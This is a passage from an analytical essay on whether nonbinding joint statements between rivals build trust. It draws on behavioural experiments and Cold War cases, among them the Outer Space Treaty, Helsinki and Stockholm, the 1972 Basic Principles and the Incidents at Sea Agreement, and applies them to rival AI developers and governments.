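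Simultaneous signals can work well. Cooper and colleagues found that players reached the best outcome 90 percent of the time with two-way signals and 53 percent with one-way signals, in a game where a player who meant to play safe had nothing to gain by misleading the other. Simultaneous signals seem to work less well when each player can see why the other might say the right thing insincerely. Rival AI companies are usually in that position, so the 50 percent in Clark, Kay and Sefton's experiment is probably a better guide to how well a joint statement would work than the 86 percent in Charness's.

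### Broken promises compared with silence

*Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) offers the best laboratory support for critics who think a statement can do harm. Its 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, received $6 in each of seven rounds and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Any money they passed tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The experimenters secretly played the partner, who returned nothing in the first two rounds and a fair $9 in every later one.

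Half the participants received notes with false promises before the first two rounds. The first promise was to return $12, and the second was "I'll really return $12 this time." The other half were treated just as badly but received no promises. Before the third round, some people in each half received a new promise, an apology or both.

The lies increased trust at first. In the second round, participants who had received promises were 35 percentage points more likely to pass the money, even though the partner had already broken one promise. By the sixth round, after several fair returns, they were 36 points less likely to pass it than participants whose partner had behaved just as badly without making promises. The curve that Schweitzer and colleagues fitted to the results implies a permanent gap of about 37 points, with a wide margin of error. Participants who had seen bad behaviour without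 lies came to trust their partner again.

Lying also made later promises much less effective. A new promise before the third round raised the probability of passing by 58 percentage points among people whose partner had not lied, but by only about 7 among those whose partner had. An apology alone had little effect in either case.

Even the successful promise only built trust sooner. By the sixth round, its effect had shrunk to about 7 points and was no longer statistically significant, because participants who had received no promise had seen enough fair returns to trust the partner anyway. A patient developer could therefore earn a rival's trust by behaving well, without promising anything. A developer that breaks a promise ends up worse off than if it had behaved badly without making one.

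Trust was easier to recover in the laboratory than it would be between governments, because participants learned in every round how much their partner would have returned, even when they kept their $6. A government that stops sharing information with a rival doesn't find out what the rival would have done with it, so it may never get the evidence that would change its mind.

The lies were also unmistakable, because the promises were for a definite sum, $12. Breaking a principle may not do as much damage as breaking such a promise, because the two sides may disagree, as Alder and Birch did, about whether anyone broke it.

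Schweitzer and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kim and others that suggests such a quarrel is harder to settle. People watched an interview with a job candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return in her previous job. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the charge was incompetence, but a denial worked better when the charge was dishonesty. So a company accused of signing in bad faith has a reason to deny everything, even if an honest account of the misunderstanding would help both sides.

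An older study gives one reason to leave a statement unenforceable. Malhotra and Murnighan found in 2002 that binding contracts can hinder trust, because people credit a partner's good behaviour to the contract instead of to the partner. A company that keeps a voluntary promise may therefore earn more trust than one that follows a compulsory rule. However, enforcement makes a company more likely to keep its promise in the first place.

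### When the proposal comes from an adversary

The players in these experiments were strangers, whereas rivals often judge a proposal partly by who made it. Psychologists call the tendency to think less of an idea because an adversary offered it reactive devaluation. During the Cold War, Lee Ross, Constance Stillinger and their colleagues asked pedestrians in the San Francisco Bay Area about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. When the researchers attributed the plan to Ronald Reagan, 90 percent thought it favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly. The figure was 80 percent when they attributed it to unnamed analysts and 44 percent when they attributed it to Mikhail Gorbachev.

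*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) found the same thing using actual negotiating proposals from a live conflict. Israeli Jews rated their own government's plan less favourably when they thought Palestinians had written it. In a second study, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs gave a lower rating to a Palestinian plan when they believed it came from the other side.

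Some people also distrusted their own government. Jewish hawks, but not Jewish doves, thought a proposal attributed to the dovish Israeli government of the time was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries. A leader who signs a statement with a rival may therefore reassure only the citizens who already wanted to cooperate. Maoz and colleagues also explored whether people interpret a proposal's terms differently depending on its supposed author. If they do, vague wording makes this easier.

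Discounting an adversary's proposal can be sensible. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010), a study of Israeli attitudes towards a two-state solution, points out that when people are unsure what a proposal is worth, an opponent's support for it is useful information. An American who knows little about AI might reasonably wonder why Beijing likes a particular definition of dangerous autonomy. Respondents in the first Israeli study had less excuse, because they turned against terms their own government had chosen.

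A joint text might avoid part of this problem, since neither side can dismiss it as the other's idea. But the rival's acceptance can also affect how people judge it. *The Effect of News Coverage Concerning the Opponents' Reaction to a Concession on Its Evaluation in the Israeli-Palestinian Conflict* found that Israeli Jews' opinion of a compromise Israel had offered depended on whether the report they read said the Palestinians had accepted or rejected it. Signing a joint statement announces the same kind of acceptance. If people take it to mean that their own side gave away too much, the signing will make the statement harder to defend at home.

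Researchers could study this directly for AI. They could show American officials Liu Chong's proposal for shared definitions, attributed to the Center for American Progress, show Chinese officials the Center's similar proposal, attributed to Liu, and see how much of the disagreement remained.

### From students to companies and governments

In a meta-analysis of social dilemmas, Balliet and Van Lange (2012) found a weaker link between trust and cooperation among groups than among individuals. Even if a statement raised trust between two companies as much as a note raises it between two students, it could therefore change their conduct less.

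The student who writes "I'll roll" also decides whether to roll. In a company, the chief executive may sign a safety accord while a product team sets the release date, and nobody on that team need feel guilty about breaking a promise they didn't make. Lawyers will usually have checked the accord's wording first, and their job is to remove the kind of definite personal promise that made the students' notes effective.

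New leaders are in the position of the players in Vanberg's experiment who inherited someone else's promise, and those players felt less bound by it. When Trump succeeded Biden, he took over an understanding about nuclear decisions that he had not made. A change of leader could also help, because a rival may be more willing to believe a new government than one that has lied to it. Participants in Schweitzer and colleagues' experiment kept the same partner throughout, so it could not show whether a replacement would have regained trust faster.

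The sums were also small. B gave up $4 by keeping a promise, whereas an AI company might give up billions by delaying a model. Sally's finding about money gives some reason for optimism, but experiments with such small stakes are weak evidence of how a company would act when its future is at risk.

Institutions, however, have reasons to keep their promises that did not apply to the anonymous students. Charness notes that people outside the laboratory often have reputations to protect, which may make coordination easier. A company or government could lose more from a known breach than a student would.

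The contrast between Charness's two games probably carries over best to organizations, because it depends mainly on incentives, which influence organizations at least as strongly as students. The results about guilt and keeping one's word are a weaker basis for predicting what a government will do. They apply most directly to a leader who made the promise personally, still holds office and has the authority to keep it.

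## Declarations between Cold War rivals that led to binding agreements

Cold War rivals agreed on general principles for outer space and European security before they accepted firm obligations, and in both cases leaders changed in between. The UN General Assembly adopted its declaration on outer space on 13 December 1963, three weeks after John F. Kennedy's death. Nikita Khrushchev was removed from power ten months later, and the two leaders' successors signed the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967. The 35 states that signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975 agreed at Stockholm in 1986 to let foreign officers inspect their military exercises, after the Soviet Union had changed leaders three times. Enough records and memoirs survive to investigate whether the principles helped to produce the obligations.

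### How the superpowers agreed on principles for space

In 1960 President Eisenhower proposed a ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on condition that the United Nations verified every launch. The Soviet Union routinely rejected such inspections. *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) describes how Kennedy dropped the condition. In 1962 a committee of his officials unanimously opposed any ban, partly because American equipment could not detect a warhead in orbit and partly because foreign inspectors might learn about American spy satellites. Kennedy overruled them and asked whether the United States had to insist on inspection in every case. In September 1963 a Soviet diplomat told Raymond Garthoff of the State Department that Moscow had been "very wary" of inspection. Garthoff replied that Washington would not demand it, and the Soviet foreign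 minister, Andrei Gromyko, soon publicly proposed a ban.

According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals*, American officials then deliberately chose a weak form for the agreement. Kennedy wanted to avoid trouble with Congress, so they settled on a nonbinding General Assembly resolution. Paul Nitze of the Defense Department found declarations of intent easier to accept because the United States would have less need for a formal way out. But when he suggested telling Congress that the resolution was not an obligation, Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected that the Soviets would pick up the phrase. Rusk said they were "starting at the bottom of the ladder of 'obligations'" and would see how far up they went.

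The officials were stricter about what the ban covered. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted the term "weapons of mass destruction" because it might allow small nuclear weapons in orbit. Their representative gave way after Rusk replied that the United States should stay out of the arrangement unless it would answer yes if asked whether the term included all nuclear weapons.

On 17 October 1963, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1884, which called on states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit. It adopted the *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States* that December. The declaration's nine principles do not mention nuclear weapons, so the 1967 Outer Space Treaty drew on both texts.

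### What passed into the treaty

All nine principles reappear in the treaty, several of them almost word for word. *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space* (UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, 2008) reprints the treaty.

| Text of 1963 | Treaty article |
|---|---|
| Principle 1: states explore space for the benefit of all | I |
| Principle 2: all states are free to explore and use space | I |
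| Principle 3: no state may claim any part of it | II |
| Principle 4: international law applies | III |
| Principle 5: states answer for what their agencies and companies do | VI |
| Principle 6: states consult others before harmful experiments | IX |
| Principle 7: states keep control of objects they have registered | VIII |
| Principle 8: launching states are liable for damage | VII |
| Principle 9: states help astronauts in distress | V |
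| Resolution 1884: no weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on celestial bodies | IV |

Unlike either text, the treaty also bans military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on the Moon, and lets each party visit the others' installations there.

The two governments submitted drafts on the same day, 16 June 1966, and began formal talks at Geneva in July. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, later recalled that the two sides already agreed on 80 percent. In *Negotiating Issues in Forming the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space*, an account from inside the American delegation, Dembling (1997) says that the first three articles largely codified the first four principles of 1963, so quick agreement on them was no surprise.

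The hard arguments were about matters the declaration had not covered. The Soviet Union wanted any country that let the United States track spacecraft from its territory to offer Soviet engineers the same facilities. Rusk warned Gromyko that on those terms their two countries might be the only ones to sign. The two sides agreed that countries would only have to consider such requests. The United States wanted access to foreign bases on the Moon at all times, but accepted reciprocal visits with advance notice.

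Other questions remained open. On 30 November 1966, eight days before negotiators announced an agreement, Goldberg still listed the definition of outer space among the unresolved problems he reported to Washington, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The treaty does not define the term. Both drafts had contained articles on settling disputes, but neither side pressed for one because they had failed to agree on the subject before. Delegates made more progress on liability. They could not agree whether a launching state should pay even when it was not at fault, so they repeated the 1963 principle and left the details to a separate convention, which came into force in 1972.

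### Why neither side had much to lose

A bomb in orbit cost more and was less accurate than a missile on the ground. Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric said in 1962 that orbiting such weapons was not a rational strategy for the foreseeable future. When senators asked in 1967 how the United States would detect a Soviet violation, Cyrus Vance, also a deputy secretary of defense, conceded that the Soviet Union could orbit a few warheads undetected, but said that so few would pose no significant threat. The treaty therefore did not need the inspections that had blocked earlier proposals.

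Both governments also kept the military uses of space that they valued. They could still fly spy satellites and send missiles through space toward a target. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, expected American military work in space to increase after ratification. Both governments gave up even less by accepting the rules for the Moon, since neither had a base there or a military reason to build one.

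This was shallow cooperation by the measure of Downs and colleagues. Buono (2025), in *The Province of All Mankind*, thinks critics go too far when they call the treaty hollow, but he also denies that it was a reliable barrier to military competition. The ban did rule out a military option. The Joint Chiefs had warned in the early 1960s that orbital weapons might soon compete with missiles, and nobody could be sure they were wrong.

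The Soviet Union was meanwhile developing a missile that would enter orbit and come down before completing a full circle of the Earth, so that it could approach the United States from the south, which early-warning radars did not cover. Its first fully successful test took place two days before the signing. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that the weapon did not violate the treaty because it never completed an orbit. Some officials at NASA and the State Department disagreed, but the White House did not want to accuse the Soviet Union of a violation over a weapon it considered inferior.

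American officials had expected this kind of argument. In a secret paper later released by the NRO, the American spy satellite agency, they predicted that Moscow would claim Resolution 1884 banned placing weapons in orbit but not building them.

### Did the declaration produce the treaty?

The written record directly links the declaration to the treaty. *Treaty Governing the Exploration of the Moon and Other Celestial Bodies*, the American draft that Goldberg (1966) submitted to the UN, opens by recalling both 1963 texts, as does the finished treaty. William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, had said at the October 1963 meeting that the government might eventually return to a treaty. Dembling's account is the best evidence that the declaration saved time, because he was at the treaty negotiations and identifies the articles on which it did.

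The declaration explains the timing of the treaty less well. For two and a half years after it, the UN's legal subcommittee worked mainly on rescuing astronauts and paying for damage. Early in 1966, a Soviet spacecraft made the first soft landing on the Moon, and American officials worried that people might land there before any agreement ruled out territorial claims. Johnson (1966), in *Statement by the President Announcing the Reaching of an Agreement*, dated progress towards the treaty from his own call for one on 7 May of that year. He had an obvious reason to choose that date, but the delegates at Geneva also treated the coming landings as their deadline.

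The two governments could have written a treaty without the 1963 declaration, because they had another model in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which bars new territorial claims and military activity there. Both the American and Soviet drafts borrowed from it. Most likely, the race to the Moon made them want a treaty in 1966, and the declaration let them write it in months. The declaration may also have made the treaty broader. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, but the declaration already applied to all of space, and the United States soon accepted the Soviet proposal that the treaty do so too.

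There is little sign that the principles made either side more trusting. The United States relied on its own surveillance to watch for violations, and kept nuclear-armed interceptors that could destroy a hostile satellite. Wheeler told the Senate that the country would need more reconnaissance and more research on anti-satellite weapons. No later agreement settled how to inspect an object in orbit. When the White House said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, Vladimir Putin denied it, and Porteous points out that the treaty offers no way to establish who is right.

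### The bargain at Helsinki

The Soviet Union had wanted a European security conference since the 1950s, chiefly to win acceptance of the borders that the Second World War had left behind. Thirty-three European states, the United States and Canada finally negotiated one between 1973 and 1975, and their leaders signed the Final Act in Helsinki on 1 August 1975. It was not a treaty. The signatories affirmed ten principles:

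1. Sovereign equality
2. Refraining from the threat or use of force
3. Inviolability of frontiers
4. Territorial integrity
5. Peaceful settlement of disputes
6. Non-intervention in internal affairs
7. Respect for human rights and fundamental freedoms
8. Equal rights and self-determination of peoples
9. Cooperation among states
10. Fulfilment in good faith of obligations under international law

The Soviet Union most wanted the third principle of the Helsinki Final Act, which declared frontiers inviolable. In return it accepted the seventh, on respect for human rights, along with more detailed passages on reuniting families, travel and the work of journalists. West Germany, which still hoped for reunification, obtained a sentence allowing states to change their frontiers peacefully and by agreement.

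The Final Act did not settle what should happen when principle six, non-intervention in internal affairs, conflicted with principle seven, respect for human rights. If one government criticized another for jailing a dissident, the second could call the criticism interference in its internal affairs.

The two sides also expected different things from better relations. According to *Détente or Razryadka?* (Stackhouse, 2013), Americans understood détente, their word for the relaxation of tension, to include better Soviet behaviour on human rights, while the Russian term, razryadka, covered only arms control, trade and respect for the Soviet Union as an equal power. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled in his memoirs that the human rights passages alarmed several Politburo members. Gromyko reassured them that the borders mattered most and that the Soviet government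 would remain master in its own house.

Many Americans thought the 1975 Helsinki Final Act favored the Soviet Union. Ronald Reagan, then preparing to run for president, said that all Americans should oppose it. Gerald Ford, who signed it, reasoned that Europe would be no worse off if the signatories broke their promises, and that freedom would advance if they kept them.

### From 25,000 troops to 13,000

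In the Final Act, governments also agreed to give at least 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. Compliance was voluntary, and the Soviet Union was expected to report only exercises within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers. In 1981 it announced a very large exercise, Zapad-81, without saying how many troops would take part, and the United States accused it of breaking the agreement.

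The signatories had also promised to meet again. Goldberg, now the chief American delegate, used the first follow-up meeting, in Belgrade in 1977–78, to criticize the Soviet treatment of dissidents. Soviet delegates called this interference, and the meeting ended with little more than a decision to hold another. The next meeting opened in Madrid in 1980 and lasted almost three years, through the imposition of martial law in Poland. It closed in September 1983, days after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner. The delegates still agreed to hold a conference in Stockholm on military confidence-building, and that its measures would have to be verifiable and cover the whole of Europe.

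When the Stockholm talks opened in January 1984, the Soviet delegation wanted broad pledges, including a treaty on the non-use of force. NATO countries wanted notifications and inspections, and saw little point in repeating a principle that everyone had already signed. In June 1984 Reagan offered to discuss reaffirming the principle if Moscow would negotiate practical measures to give it effect. Progress remained slow until after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. In August 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, came to Stockholm and announced that the Soviet Union would accept inspection on its territory. Oleg Grinevsky, who led the Soviet delegation, later said that Akhromeyev had opposed this and that Gorbachev had overruled him.

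The conference finished its work the following month. Its rules were much stricter than those of 1975:

| | Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Size at which states announce a land exercise | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Soviet territory covered | 250 km from its European frontiers | Everything west of the Urals |
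| Foreign observers | At the host's discretion | Compulsory from 17,000 troops |
| Inspection | None | Up to three a year in each country, with no right of refusal |

A government that received a request for inspection had 24 hours to answer and had to admit the inspectors within 36 hours of the request. The inspectors could stay for 48 hours. In August 1987, American officers used the new right to inspect a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

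Like the Final Act, the Stockholm Document was politically rather than legally binding, but it set out what each army had to do and by when, and it allowed rival states to check. In 1990, the NATO and Warsaw Pact countries, which had also taken part in the Stockholm Document, agreed to a legally binding treaty limiting their tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe.

### The "Helsinki effect"

The political scientist Daniel Thomas makes the strongest case for the Final Act in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001). He argues that its human rights principle helped end communist rule in Europe, although few of the signatory governments expected the principle to matter much.

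In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others in Moscow formed a group to record Soviet breaches of the Final Act. Czechoslovak dissidents cited the Act in Charter 77 the following January. These activists sent their evidence abroad, where campaigners and a new commission of the US Congress pressed Western governments to raise it. Those governments could do so regularly at the follow-up meetings. In Thomas's account, this pressure made repression more damaging to the governments that used it and helped independent movements survive. The pressure also gave reformers in Moscow a reason to loosen controls, because Gorbachev had to show progress on human rights to get the relations he wanted with the West.

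Dobrynin's memoirs partly support this. He wrote that the Final Act became a manifesto for dissidents, which the Soviet leadership had not imagined possible. But it did not protect them. A Soviet court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp in 1978, and only three members of the Moscow group were still free when it announced in September 1982 that it was disbanding.

Other scholars consider different causes decisive. Archie Brown, in *The Gorbachev Factor* (1996), argues that nobody in the 1985 Politburo except Gorbachev would have attempted comparable reforms. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth emphasize that the Soviet economy could no longer afford the rivalry. Stephen Kotkin, in *Uncivil Society* (2009), blames the fall of the Eastern European regimes on the failures of their ruling establishments, and doubts that organized dissidents brought them down, except in Poland.

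These explanations are partly compatible, because a reforming leader may need arguments and allies, and the Final Act supplied some of both. But the change of leader fits the timing better. The Final Act was signed almost ten years before Gorbachev took over, and Soviet treatment of dissidents grew harsher for much of that time.

Even if Thomas is entirely right, the Final Act worked because dissidents and Western governments used it to accuse the Soviet Union of breaking its word, not because it made rivals trust each other. At Belgrade, these accusations made relations more hostile. Governments that remember Helsinki have reason to be more careful about signing vague principles at a rival's request.

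### What Stockholm owed to Helsinki

The human rights story cannot explain much about the Stockholm Document, because Gorbachev's main political reforms came after it was adopted in September 1986. The Final Act contributed to the document through the promise to keep meeting. The Madrid meeting was a follow-up to Helsinki, and without it the Stockholm conference would not have taken the form it did. The process also produced a concession before Gorbachev came to power, when Leonid Brezhnev offered in 1981 to extend the notification rules as far as the Urals if the West made concessions of its own.

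Soviet leaders had resisted inspection for decades, and Grinevsky's account attributes their change of position to Gorbachev. In December 1987, two years after he and Reagan declared that a nuclear war could not be won, they signed a treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles, with far more intrusive inspections than those agreed at Stockholm. That treaty came out of separate negotiations, so Gorbachev did not need the Helsinki process to accept foreign inspectors, but the process gave him an early opportunity. The next follow-up meeting, due in Vienna in November 1986, also put pressure on the Stockholm negotiators to finish.

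The Stockholm rules grew out of the least ambitious part of the Final Act. Delegates had experience with a notification threshold of 25,000 troops and could negotiate a lower one. They also knew from Zapad-81 what a government might leave out of its notice. The principle of refraining from force contained no comparable terms to negotiate, and in 1986 they simply reaffirmed it.

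## Declarations after which the postponed dispute returned

The United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972. One listed twelve principles for relations between the two countries, and the other set rules to keep their naval ships from colliding. By 1976 American politicians were accusing Moscow of betraying the principles, but the two navies still met every year to review their near misses.

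### What Nixon and Brezhnev signed

President Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the principles on 29 May. The American Presidency Project publishes the text as *Basic Principles of Relations Between the United States of America*. The two governments agreed that there was no alternative to "peaceful coexistence". They promised to do their utmost to avoid military confrontations and to "always exercise restraint". They recognized that "efforts to obtain unilateral advantage at the expense of the other, directly or indirectly" were inconsistent with these aims. They also accepted a special responsibility to prevent conflicts that would increase international tensions.

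The principles did not define an advantage or distinguish seeking one from ordinary competition for allies. The twelfth principle also left each country's earlier obligations to other countries unaffected. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty of friendship with Egypt the year before and was arming it against Israel, so a Soviet lawyer could argue that the arms shipments were allowed. The tenth principle provided for joint commissions where feasible, but the governments never created one to prevent crises.

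According to American Foreign Relations, the Soviet Union drafted the text and the United States accepted it without significant changes. The Americans had time to ask for some. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, went through drafts with Brezhnev and Gromyko on a secret visit to Moscow in April, according to the CIA's *Historical Research Project No. 1454 United States-Soviet Summits 1972-1979* (1985), a once-classified study by State Department historians. The study also records that when the summit opened, Nixon admitted to Brezhnev that he had not yet told his own secretary of state, William Rogers, about the document. Brezhnev was sympathetic and arranged to introduce the draft in a way that would avoid embarrassment. The next morning Nixon told the Soviet leaders that the two countries could not work together by "mushy sentimentality or glossing over differences which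 exist". He signed the principles six days later.

Soviet leaders valued the document because it implied that they were America's equals. Kissinger had encouraged this view in April, when he told Brezhnev that Washington was dealing with him as a complete equal, with no pretence of superior strength, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. A superpower that took equality seriously could expect clients and a say in every region, as the United States had. In established Soviet doctrine, "peaceful coexistence" ruled out war between the two blocs but not the struggle between their social systems, which included support for liberation movements. Brezhnev said publicly at a dinner for Fidel Castro in June 1972 that the ideological struggle would not weaken.

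Nixon and Kissinger cared more about the promise of restraint. The State Department historians also heard, apparently from Helmut Sonnenfeldt of Kissinger's staff, that the two men had been generous about equality because they hoped the Soviets would help the United States leave Vietnam gracefully.

George (1983), in *Managing U.S.-Soviet Rivalry*, the standard study of the episode, explains how the text came to contain important ambiguities about the aims of crisis prevention and how the two sides would carry it out. Both governments then made these ambiguities more dangerous by overselling the text as a sort of charter for détente, partly because Nixon and Kissinger needed support at home for a long and unfamiliar policy. Describing it that way would make it hard for an American president to explain later that it didn't cover Africa.

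Kissinger was also seeking an advantage. He obtained "the blandest possible" passage on the Middle East in the summit's communiqué because he believed that blander wording would leave the radical Arab states more disenchanted with Moscow. Within two months Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, expelled his Soviet military advisers, which gave the United States an advantage. The historians in the CIA file, citing Sadat's memoirs, say that the communiqué and the Basic Principles, which included a pledge against unilateral advantage, were of great importance in his decision. They call this the principles' main practical effect.

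### The October war

At the 1972 summit, Brezhnev suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union promise not to use nuclear weapons against each other. Nixon and Kissinger thought this would cause trouble with NATO and China. Over the following year they negotiated it down to the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, signed on 22 June 1973, in which the two governments promised to consult urgently if relations between them, or with other countries, seemed to risk nuclear conflict. The journalist Robert Kleiman noticed that Soviet comments on the agreement were far more joyful than American ones. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that it had "achieved little that was positive".

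During the same visit, Brezhnev pressed Nixon to agree with him on the terms of a Middle East peace. The State Department historians describe this as an attempt to bully Nixon into a secret deal. Soviet officials could describe it as the kind of warning the principles called for, since Brezhnev had told the Americans that the region might otherwise go to war.

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October. Soviet leaders had learned of the plan a few days earlier and had begun flying their civilians out, but did not tell Washington. American critics of détente considered this a plain breach of the promise to prevent conflicts. Soviet leaders disagreed because warning Washington would have meant betraying their allies to Israel's main supporter. Both superpowers then flew weapons to their clients. On the third day of the war, Kissinger said publicly that détente could not survive irresponsibility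 in any area, including the Middle East.

The worst moment came after a ceasefire broke down and Israeli forces surrounded an Egyptian army. On 24 October Brezhnev proposed that the two countries send troops together, and added that if the United States refused he might have to consider acting alone. That night the United States put its forces around the world on higher alert. Washington replied in Nixon's name that unilateral action would violate both the 1972 principles and the 1973 agreement. Brezhnev could have answered that the United States had raised a nuclear alert instead of holding the urgent consultations the 1973 agreement required.

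The confrontation ended within about a day. A defender of détente might credit the leaders' habit of writing to each other, but the principles themselves seem to have contributed only material for the reply to Brezhnev. Kissinger then ran most of the peace diplomacy without the Soviet Union, which gave Moscow its own complaint about unilateral advantage.

### Angola

Portugal had promised Angola independence in November 1975, and three armed movements were fighting to rule it. The Soviet Union armed one of them. The United States secretly funded the other two, and South African troops invaded in October to support them. Cuba sent thousands of soldiers with Soviet weapons to help the Soviet-backed movement, which had won by early 1976.

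Kissinger, by then secretary of state, told senators in January 1976 that the Soviet intervention was incompatible with the principles of restraint. Brezhnev told a Communist Party congress the next month that détente could not abolish the laws of class struggle. Each man's statement matched how his side had understood the principles in 1972. But both governments had sought an advantage at the other's expense, in the plain sense of the text, and the United States objected mainly because it had lost.

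President Ford, competing with Reagan for the Republican nomination, announced he would stop using the word "détente". The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Style Detente*, a conservative critique, later added Mozambique, Ethiopia and Afghanistan to the list of places where Soviet influence had spread. Kissinger (1982), in *The Detente Dilemma*, complained that the same policy had been urged on the administration, hailed as a turning point and then blamed.

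The two governments would have quarrelled over Angola even without the Basic Principles, but signing them let each accuse the other of bad faith as well as aggression. It is uncertain how much this mattered. The State Department historians say that other business from the 1972 summit gave opponents of détente their opportunity, particularly a grain sale in which Soviet buyers outwitted the Americans and the way Kissinger had negotiated the limits on missiles. The White House had kept two documents about missile submarines secret, and when they became public in 1974, Senator Henry Jackson used them to allege a sell-out.

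The missile agreement was also misunderstood, even though it used exact figures. Kissinger insisted on a rule that missile silos could grow by no more than 15 percent. He did not realize at the time that the rule allowed 32 percent more volume, because a silo can grow in both depth and width.

### The agreement between the navies

Soviet and American warships bumped and buzzed each other throughout the 1960s. *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* gives two serious collisions, in April 1970 and October 1971, as the reason both sides finally acted. Naval staff negotiated the treaty in only two sessions of nine days each.

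The Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed on 25 May 1972, required ships to keep well clear of each other and avoid manoeuvres that would hinder the other side's formations (Raynova, 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*). It barred crews from staging mock attacks or shining searchlights at the other ship's bridge. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side also had to give notice of dangerous activities (usually three to five days ahead), report incidents through naval attachés, and meet the other side every year to review how the rules were working.

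This agreement postponed a dispute too. The Soviet navy wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, but the Americans refused and preferred general rules of conduct. The Soviets accepted this on the understanding that they could raise the matter again. Moss, a historian writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, notes that the two countries had still not settled it 45 years later. They managed without a fixed distance because captains already shared a professional understanding of "well clear" from the international rules of navigation. If two captains disagreed about an encounter, their admirals would discuss it within a year.

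The airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage on the way to the first review, in Washington in May 1973. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, his host, Vice Admiral "Blackie" Weinel, falsely told him that the Americans hadn't finished searching it. Alekseyev was delighted. According to Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016), he told everyone in Washington how honest Weinel was and that he trusted him completely. More usefully, the meeting extended the agreement to merchant ships.

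The rules faced a harder test in April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the agreement six times in eight days around the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. After two more incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review. Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that a Pentagon legal adviser objected that the review was the place to seek redress for violations. The Americans went to Moscow as planned but declined the sightseeing, and their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

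The procedure also worked after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner in September 1983. Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for wreckage, the United States protested under the agreement, and the harassment stopped. Earlier that year John Lehman, the secretary of the navy, had said that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at the annual meeting, "those practices stopped". The Americans had also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers.

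Winkler reports that incidents fell substantially in the first decade, though he gives no annual figures. The State Department historians called the agreement the longest lasting and most useful of the summit's minor accords. But it did not end dangerous flying. Russian attack aircraft made repeated low passes over the USS *Donald Cook* in 2016, and in 2017 a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane. Delegations still met in July 2019, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019). Defense Mirror's *U S Russian Navies Discuss Air Naval Interceptions* reported that they skipped 2020 because of the pandemic but met again in 2021.

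Part of the explanation is that the subject was easy. Neither navy wanted to lose a ship by accident, and a crew can tell without inspectors when another ship has tried to ram it. An Air University review of Winkler's book points out that navies cooperate because of political tension as well as despite it. Still, each side gave up forms of harassment it had found useful, so the agreement was not completely shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense of the word.

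### Agreeing on inspection in 1961

The Basic Principles obscured a disagreement that had been visible in an earlier statement. On 20 September 1961, John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, and Valerian Zorin, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, agreed on eight principles for negotiating "general and complete disarmament". The sixth required strict international control from beginning to end, by inspectors with unrestricted access to all places as necessary for effective verification.

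McCloy and Zorin disagreed about what inspectors would count. If a country with 1,000 bombers promised to destroy 300, the Soviet Union would let inspectors watch the 300 being destroyed. The United States also wanted them to check that only 700 remained. McCloy had proposed a sentence requiring this but dropped it because Zorin would not accept it. In a letter the same day, McCloy wrote that his government still held this position. Zorin replied that the Soviet Union favoured control over disarmament but opposed control over the weapons that states kept, which he said would amount to legalized espionage.

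Both sides had good reasons. A country could have cheated by hiding 200 bombers without breaking any rule the inspectors could enforce. But the Soviet Union in 1961 had far fewer long-range missiles than it wanted the world to believe, and inspectors free to count them would have discovered this.

The UN General Assembly welcomed the principles in December, and a new committee of eighteen countries took them up in Geneva in March 1962. The committee made no progress on general disarmament, largely because of the question in the letters. But in 1963 the superpowers agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water, where each could detect tests from outside the other's territory.

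Because McCloy and Zorin published their disagreement along with their agreement, the later deadlock disappointed people, but neither government could say the other had misled it or broken a promise. Few signatories take this easy precaution, and leaders who want a summit to look like a success have a reason to avoid it.

### An appropriate time for a reactor

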